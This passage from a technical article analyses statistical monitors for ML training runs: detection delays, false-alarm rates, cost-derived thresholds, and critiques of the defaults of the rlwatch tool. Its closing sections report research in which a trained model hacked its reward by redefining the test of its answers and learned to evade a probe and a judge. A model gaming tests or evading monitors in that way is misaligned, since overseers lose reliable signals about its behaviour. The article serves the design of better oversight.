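The 11.5-token delay is an average over the 24% of onsets that the detector caught. Such an average makes detectors that catch only the easiest changes look faster. The boosted trees had a longer average delay than the recurrent network with a CUSUM, but they caught two-thirds more onsets, and the extra ones may have been harder. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

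Short sequences make the problem worse, because a sequence can end before a slow alarm occurs, and the average then omits that case. Itkin's calculation for correlated data predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which Itkin concludes is ten times too long. But the texts average only about 120 tokens, so delays that long could hardly appear among the caught onsets. The prediction is about twice the measured delay when misses are included.

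The share of onsets caught can also be misleading. If an onset comes at token 60 of a 120-token text, a detector that raises alarms at random, once per 100 tokens on average, will raise its first alarm after the onset in 25% of texts, with an average delay of 27 tokens. On these assumptions, the linear classifier hardly beats chance. The recurrent network catches 24% to 30% of onsets, which is close to the random detector's rate, so its short delays are better evidence of real detection than the share it catches.

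Delay is often measured only over runs in which the method detected the change. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025), for example, reports delays this way for its simulations. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, prove that the resulting average is biased downward, and correct it with a method from medicine. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, we know only that their survival time is at least as long as the study. Likewise, a run that ends without an alarm puts a lower limit on the delay.

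The Kaplan–Meier estimator goes through the observed delays in order. At each delay t_j, it multiplies the estimated probability of still having no alarm by 1 − d_j/n_j, where n_j is the number of runs still being watched and d_j is the number that raise an alarm at t_j. The area under the resulting curve is the estimated average delay.

Suppose five reward model runs fail. Two raise alarms, after 10 and 40 steps, and the other three end without one, 20, 100 and 100 steps after the failure. The average over caught failures is 25 steps. In the estimator, the probability of having no alarm falls to 4/5 at step 10. By step 40 only three runs remain, so it falls to 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53. The area up to step 100 is

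10 × 1 + 30 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.53 ≈ 66 steps.

Even 66 is too low, because more than half of the failures would still have no alarm at step 100. Any estimate of the missing part requires an assumption about later alarms.

The estimator also assumes that when a run ends is independent of the delay. This assumption fails if developers stop runs that look bad before the chart signals. A simpler option is to compare detectors at the same rate of missed failures, as *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) does for faulty sensors. Ideally, tests on reward models would let some failed runs continue to their planned end.

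### A controller tested with a planted shock

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) tests every update before keeping it. After the optimizer proposes new weights, a controller computes their loss y on 16 fixed held-out examples. It also keeps an exponentially weighted average ŷ of the earlier accepted losses. The controller keeps the update if y − ŷ is at most a tolerance ε, and otherwise restores the previous weights and optimizer state. This is a Shewhart limit on a residual, except that ε is chosen rather than derived from a false-alarm rate.

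In Or's experiment, an image classifier and a small text model each trained for 250 steps, with 20 random seeds. Starting at step 120, the gradients were multiplied by 300 for ten steps. The controller rolled back the harmful updates, which limited the rise in loss and sped up recovery.

The shock exaggerates the benefit of a rollback. Both models used AdamW, a variant of Adam. With its default β₂ of 0.999, ten such gradients inflate v, the running average of squared gradients, by a factor of several thousand, and only about 11% of the excess decays in the remaining 120 steps. Without a rollback, the optimizer takes tiny steps for the rest of the run, which probably explains part of the slow recovery.

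Almost any rule can detect a shock this large, so the test can't show which rule would detect a small failure. A Shewhart chart beats a CUSUM on very large shifts, for instance, but is far slower on small ones. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar contrast in records of escalator faults and repairs. Its CUSUM would have raised an alarm by the 16th observation even with a limit set for an average run length of about 3,000. A Shewhart chart raised no alarm even with a limit set for an average run length of 50.

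Like a trailing median, the controller's reference follows a slow failure. If the held-out loss rises by s per step, the gap between the loss and the reference, y − ŷ, settles at s/α, where α is the weight of the newest value in the average. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 (both invented), the controller would accept a rise of 0.05 at every step, or 5 over 100 steps. This is consistent with Or's guarantee, which limits each accepted loss to ŷ + ε but doesn't stop ŷ from rising.

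With such a small probe, the controller could also miss a failure confined to one subject, such as medicine. If medical answers make up 3% of a reward model's preference pairs, 16 randomly chosen pairs have a 61% chance of including none.

Or's paper reports few rollbacks outside the shock, but its 20 runs have only 240 ordinary steps each, for a total of 4,800. Even with no false alarms, that would show with 95% confidence only that the average run length before a false alarm is at least about 1,600 steps.

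The design does suit large loss spikes in a reward model, because it can undo a harmful update before training builds on it. The share of computation that testing adds depends on the batch size. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, testing 16 pairs after every update adds about 8% to a step on 64 pairs, but 67% to a step on eight. Testing every tenth update would reduce the added computation to about 7% for batches of eight, but up to nine more updates could then build on a harmful one before the controller tests the result.

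## Running several charts and responding to alarms

The three failures show up in different signals, so a developer needs several charts to detect them all. Run-wide averages can also hide a failure. Microsoft (2026) describes the training of tool-using agents in which the loss, reward and average KL divergence stayed stable while extreme updates became more common in contexts that involved tools. Charts for separate parts of the data can expose such problems, but each new chart adds false alarms.

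### The joint false-alarm rate

If 20 independent charts each have γ = 60,000, together they raise a false alarm about every 3,000 steps. In a 3,000-step run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, compared with 5% for a single chart.

Restoring the joint false alarm rate requires multiplying each chart's γ by 20, to 1.2 million. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5, this raises the threshold from 9.1 to 12.1 and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 19 steps to 25.

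Charts in a training run are rarely independent, since one bad batch can raise the loss and the gradient norm together. The correction still limits the risk of a false alarm, because that risk is at most the sum of the charts' separate risks, but it may be stricter than necessary. If all 20 charts always signalled together, their joint false alarm rate would be that of one chart, and the six extra steps of delay would bring no benefit.

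The developer can use control runs to set a joint threshold that accounts for the correlation between charts. The developer divides each chart's statistic by its nominal threshold and records the largest ratio in each run. As with a single chart, keeping the risk at 5% takes 19 control runs.

### Pooling weak evidence

Separate charts are slow to detect a failure that shifts several signals slightly. If a failure shifts five of 20 independent signals by half a standard deviation each, each affected signal provides 0.125 nats per step, and a separate chart with γ = 1.2 million needs log γ / I, or about 112 steps. The five signals together provide 0.625 nats per step, so a chart that pooled them would need about 18 steps at γ = 60,000.

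The developer may not know which five signals will move. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes running one CUSUM for every possible set of affected signals and raising each threshold by log(1/w), where w is the weight given to that set in advance. There are 15,504 ways to choose five signals from 20, so with equal weights each threshold rises by 9.6 nats and the delay grows to about 33 steps, still far less than 112.

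Detection requires more evidence when the sizes of the shifts are unknown. For K signals, Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on the evidence needed in the worst case, which is approximately log γ + (K/2) log log γ. With 20 signals and γ = 60,000, the first term is 11 nats and the second is 24. Specifying likely patterns in advance, such as a rising loss with falling accuracy, therefore helps. A simpler method adds up the signals' CUSUM statistics and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This method also works when the signals change at different times.

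### When each stream has its own response

If any alarm would pause the whole run, the developer needs to limit the chance of even one false alarm. But when an alarm affects only one stream, such as when a team retrains one of 100 annotators, the team may accept a few false alarms if most of the annotators it retrains really have deteriorated. The expected share of false alarms among all alarms is called the false discovery rate.

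In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out a conflict between the false discovery rate and the average run length. If nothing ever changes, a chart with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm. A team that acts on the first alarm then has a false discovery rate of 100%, however long the alarm took.

One proposal is to keep the false discovery rate divided by the expected monitoring time at or below a limit α. The rule computes an e-detector for each of K streams, finds the largest r for which the r-th largest value is at least K/(αr), and flags the streams with the r largest values. Setting α to 0.05/400 keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% over at most 400 observations. With 100 streams, a single stream is then flagged on its own only if its value reaches 800,000, but ten streams can be flagged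 together if each reaches 80,000.

In the simulations, 10 or 50 of 100 streams shifted by half a standard deviation. The delays below are the average number of observations until a rule had flagged 80% of the shifted streams.

| Rule | Chance of any alarm when nothing changes | Delay, 10 changes | Delay, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted thresholds, 800,000/r | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Fixed threshold, 800,000 | 3% | 104 | 112 |
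| Fixed threshold, 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

The information rate explains most of the gain from sorting. Flagging eight streams together lowers the threshold by log 8 ≈ 2.1 nats, which at 0.125 nats per observation saves about 17 observations, compared with a measured gain of 19.

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) presents SHEREF, a method that allows data streams to join and leave, as annotators do. Its threshold starts low and rises with time. SHEREF controls the false discovery rate on any date fixed in advance, but not at the first alarm, so it suits a weekly review of annotators better than immediate action on an alarm.

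### A threshold from costs

A 5% risk of a false alarm is only a convention, and a developer who can estimate costs can derive the threshold instead. Suppose a false alarm costs c_f, each step of delay costs c_d, and a failure begins at each step with probability p. If the failure provides I nats per step, the average cost per step is about

c_f/γ + p·c_d·log γ / I.

Raising γ reduces the first term and increases the second. The derivative, −c_f/γ² + p·c_d/(Iγ), is zero at

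γ* = c_f·I / (p·c_d).

For example, suppose a false alarm forces the team to replay 250 steps and each step of delay wastes one step. With one failure per 2,000 steps and I = 0.5, γ* is 250 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 250,000. If each step of delay wastes ten steps instead, γ* falls to 25,000. The formula log γ / I overstates a CUSUM's delay by a roughly constant amount, but a constant offset does not change γ*.

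Setting γ too low is worse than setting it too high. In the first example, a γ ten times too low raises the average cost by 50%, while a γ ten times too high raises it by only 10%. A developer unsure of p should therefore lean toward the higher threshold.

At γ*, the number of false alarms per real failure is c_d/(c_f·I), or one false alarm per 125 real failures in the example. This ratio doesn't depend on p. In Shiryaev's Bayesian calculation with ρ = 1/2,000, a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic of 250,000 also means odds of 125 to 1 that a failure has happened.

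The formula breaks down in several situations:

- For a failure that provides very little evidence, such as 0.005 nats per step, γ* is 2,500 but log γ / I is about 1,560 steps. The next failure may begin before the chart detects the first.
- For a very large spike, a higher threshold adds no delay, so the tradeoff disappears.
- Near the end of a run, a long delay can waste only the few steps that remain.
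- The cost of delay may grow faster than the delay, as when a policy spreads a hack through its outputs.

Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's solution to the last problem. If the penalty for each further step of delay is β times the one before, the best chart is a CUSUM that adds log β to every increment. For growth of 10% per step, log β is 0.095, so a chart for a one-standard-deviation shift falls by an average of 0.405 nats per healthy step instead of 0.5. A chart that would otherwise fall by less than 0.095 nats per healthy step will drift upward even when nothing is wrong, because the penalty for delay grows faster than the evidence that training is healthy.

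Factories have long used cost to choose the settings of their control charts. *Economically Optimum Design of Cusum Charts* chooses the sample size, sampling interval and threshold this way, and a developer could do the same for the size and frequency of audits. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a 1986 model by Lorenzen and Vance, which also includes the time needed to find and remove the cause of a problem. However, *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) argues that Lorenzen and Vance's formula is wrong for charts that accumulate evidence.

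### Matching the response to the evidence

A false alarm does more harm if it triggers a rollback than if it only sends a message to an engineer. One chart can therefore have several thresholds, as in K2-Horizon's monitor, where a looser test only sent a notification and a stricter one restarted training. The table applies the cost formula to each of four responses, with p = 1/2,000, I = 0.5 and a delay cost of 1. The false-alarm costs are invented.

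| Response | Cost of a false alarm, in steps | γ* | Threshold h (k = 0.5) | Delay | Risk in 3,000 healthy steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify an engineer | 5 | 5,000 | 6.7 | 14 | 45% |
| Audit extra outputs | 20 | 20,000 | 8.0 | 16 | 14% |
| Pause the run | 50 | 50,000 | 9.0 | 18 | 6% |
| Roll back | 250 | 250,000 | 10.6 | 21 | 1% |

The 20 steps counted for auditing a false alarm include the audit's mistakes. If the audit itself uses the equivalent of 10 steps and wrongly confirms 4% of false alarms, each leading to a 250-step rollback, the average loss per false alarm is 10 + 0.04 × 250 = 20 steps. False rollbacks then occur about once in 500,000 steps, half as often as when the chart triggers rollbacks directly. The first alarm also comes five steps sooner than it does with direct rollbacks, so the audit saves time if its results arrive within five steps.

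Such an audit can be small. In the earlier example, a hack widened the average gap between proxy reward and audit score by 0.05, and the gap's standard deviation was 0.12. With 64 independent outputs, a test that wrongly confirms 4% of false alarms would detect this hack 94% of the time. The audit must use new outputs, because those that triggered the alarm are likely to look unusually bad even if nothing is wrong.

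Some signals justify skipping the intermediate steps. The *Playbook* in the documentation for rlwatch, an open-source monitor for reinforcement learning runs, recommends stopping immediately and returning to a checkpoint if the loss becomes infinite or undefined. If reward variance jumps, it recommends reading the outputs first. It also warns that lowering the learning rate will not stop reward hacking, because the policy will still converge on the exploit, only more slowly.

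### Restarting after an alarm

If an investigation finds nothing wrong, the chart should restart from zero. Without a reset, the statistic may stay near the threshold and cross it repeatedly on the same evidence.

After a repair, the CUSUM can begin with the head start described earlier. Lucas and Crosier (2000), in *Fast initial response for CUSUM quality-control schemes*, recommend the head start especially at start-up and after an alarm. Polunchenko (2016), in *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart*, found that a Shiryaev–Roberts chart also responds faster to an early shift if it starts from a positive value.

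A rollback has to reach a checkpoint from before the failure. If the team saves one every 250 steps and detection takes 21 steps, there is about an 8% chance that the latest checkpoint already contains the failure. With a delay of 150 steps, the chance is 60%. The team can use the CUSUM's estimate of the onset to choose a checkpoint, then go back one further to allow for error. The monitor should also remove the discarded steps from any trailing baseline, or the failure will raise that baseline.

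### What common settings imply

Current tools mostly use fixed multipliers and counts. rlwatch's *Detectors* lists rules for policy entropy, KL divergence, reward variance and several other signals, most with a warning level and a critical level. The documentation gives no false-alarm rates, but some can be calculated if the data are independent and normally distributed.

| Default rule | Average run length |
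|---|---|
| KL divergence 3 standard deviations above its mean (warning) | 740 steps |
| KL divergence 4.5 standard deviations above its mean (critical) | 290,000 steps |
| Reward variance 3 times its baseline, 8 rewards per step | 265 steps |
| Reward variance 3 times its baseline, 64 rewards per step | practically unlimited |
| Average reward moving in one direction for 50 steps | practically unlimited |

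The KL figures assume a known mean and standard deviation. Estimating both from the default window of 100 steps lowers the run lengths to about 560 and 100,000.

The moving window also limits what the rule can detect. According to rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion*, the baseline silently follows a slow drift. A linear rise in KL divergence can't trigger the alarm at any speed. The latest value is about 50 steps' worth of growth above the window's mean, but the rise also gives the window a standard deviation of about 29 steps' worth, so the ratio of the two never exceeds about 1.75, apart from noise. Growth of 10% per step would bring the ratio to about 4.6 and trigger the critical alarm. An optional setting freezes the baseline, which makes slow drift detectable.

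rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* freezes its variance baseline after 20 steps, following a warm-up of 50. In CHERRL, one hack had its reference onset at step 68, so the baseline would have included the start of the hack. Healthy learning can also trigger the rule. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate rises from 5% to just over 17%, the variance triples.

A second check tests at every step whether the latest rewards (up to 200) form two clusters, and issues a warning when the p-value is below 0.05. Repeating a fixed-sample test this way raises the false-alarm rate, which is the problem sequential methods were designed to avoid. Rewards of 0 and 1 can also trigger the warning because they form two clusters from the start.

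rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes the opposite extreme. Its rule requires the average reward to move in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps. Random fluctuations around a constant average would almost never do this, but neither would a noisy reward during a hack. Even if the average rose by a full standard deviation of its noise at every step, 24% of steps would still show a decrease. The documentation also acknowledges that the rule can't distinguish hacking from legitimate learning, and gives it only a warning level.

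To prevent too many messages, rlwatch's *Alerts* specifies a 100-step cooldown before a detector can repeat an alert of the same severity, and a maximum of 50 alerts per run. The cooldown reduces repeats but doesn't prevent the first false alarm. The cap covers all detectors, so one faulty detector could use up all 50 alerts before a real failure.

rlwatch's *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)* demonstrates the tool on a small model with a learning rate ten times too high, and the entropy alarm goes off within about 150 steps. This is evidence that the tool detects a large failure, but one healthy run without an alert shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a false alarm is below 95%.

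von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, similarly recommends investigating if the average answer length changes by more than 30% or its variance by more than 50%. Suppose a team applies both limits to batches of 64 answers whose lengths are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half the mean. The limit on the mean would give a false alarm about once in 600,000 batches, and the limit on the variance about once in 150. Percentages that look similar can imply very different false-alarm rates.

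### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

A developer may use a monitor to change the reward instead of raising an alarm, for example by penalising every output the monitor flags. Training then favours outputs that the monitor does not flag, whether or not they are honest. The monitor's scores from earlier healthy runs are no longer a valid baseline, and a chart of the share of outputs flagged may stay level while reward hacking spreads.

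In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured this effect in a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten runs per setting. In their main task, the model solved programming problems but could redefine the function that tested its answers. One monitor was a language model judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still led to hacking.

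Monitors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict their performance during training. Simulated monitors that made random errors and had overall accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. Under the judge's penalty, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. These explanations made the judge slightly less accurate.

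Keeping a second judge out of the reward gives only partial protection. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. An audit score from a similar judge could therefore become less reliable along with the monitor.

Weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking, while stronger ones suppressed it but encouraged the policy to evade the probe. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the policy from shifting its activations to evade the probe, but the policy could still learn hacks that the probe had never recognised. Dropping outputs brought no benefit with the judge.

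Easier problems also helped. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems led to hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems and more sensitive thresholds with either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped outputs. In a medical chat task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these combinations reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In a biography task, where the policy invented facts, the combination with the judge reduced hacking by 86 points, and the one with the probe by only 9. All the tasks had known loopholes, so unfamiliar hacks may be harder to suppress.

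A weaker monitor also slows detection, as the biography probe shows. It caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the runs. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of honest outputs and the policy starts hacking in 10% of its answers. At 68% recall, the flagged share rises from 5% to 11.3%, and a CUSUM needs about 440 outputs to detect the change at one false alarm per million. At 30% recall, the share rises only to 7.5%, and detection takes about 2,400.

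Repeatedly rolling back after alarms can select for runs that evade the monitor, even if the monitor never affects the reward. If nine in ten attempts lead to hacking and the monitor misses one in ten hacked runs, nearly half of the runs that finish without an alarm are hacked. Closing the loophole lowers that share, while retrying with a new random seed leaves it unchanged.
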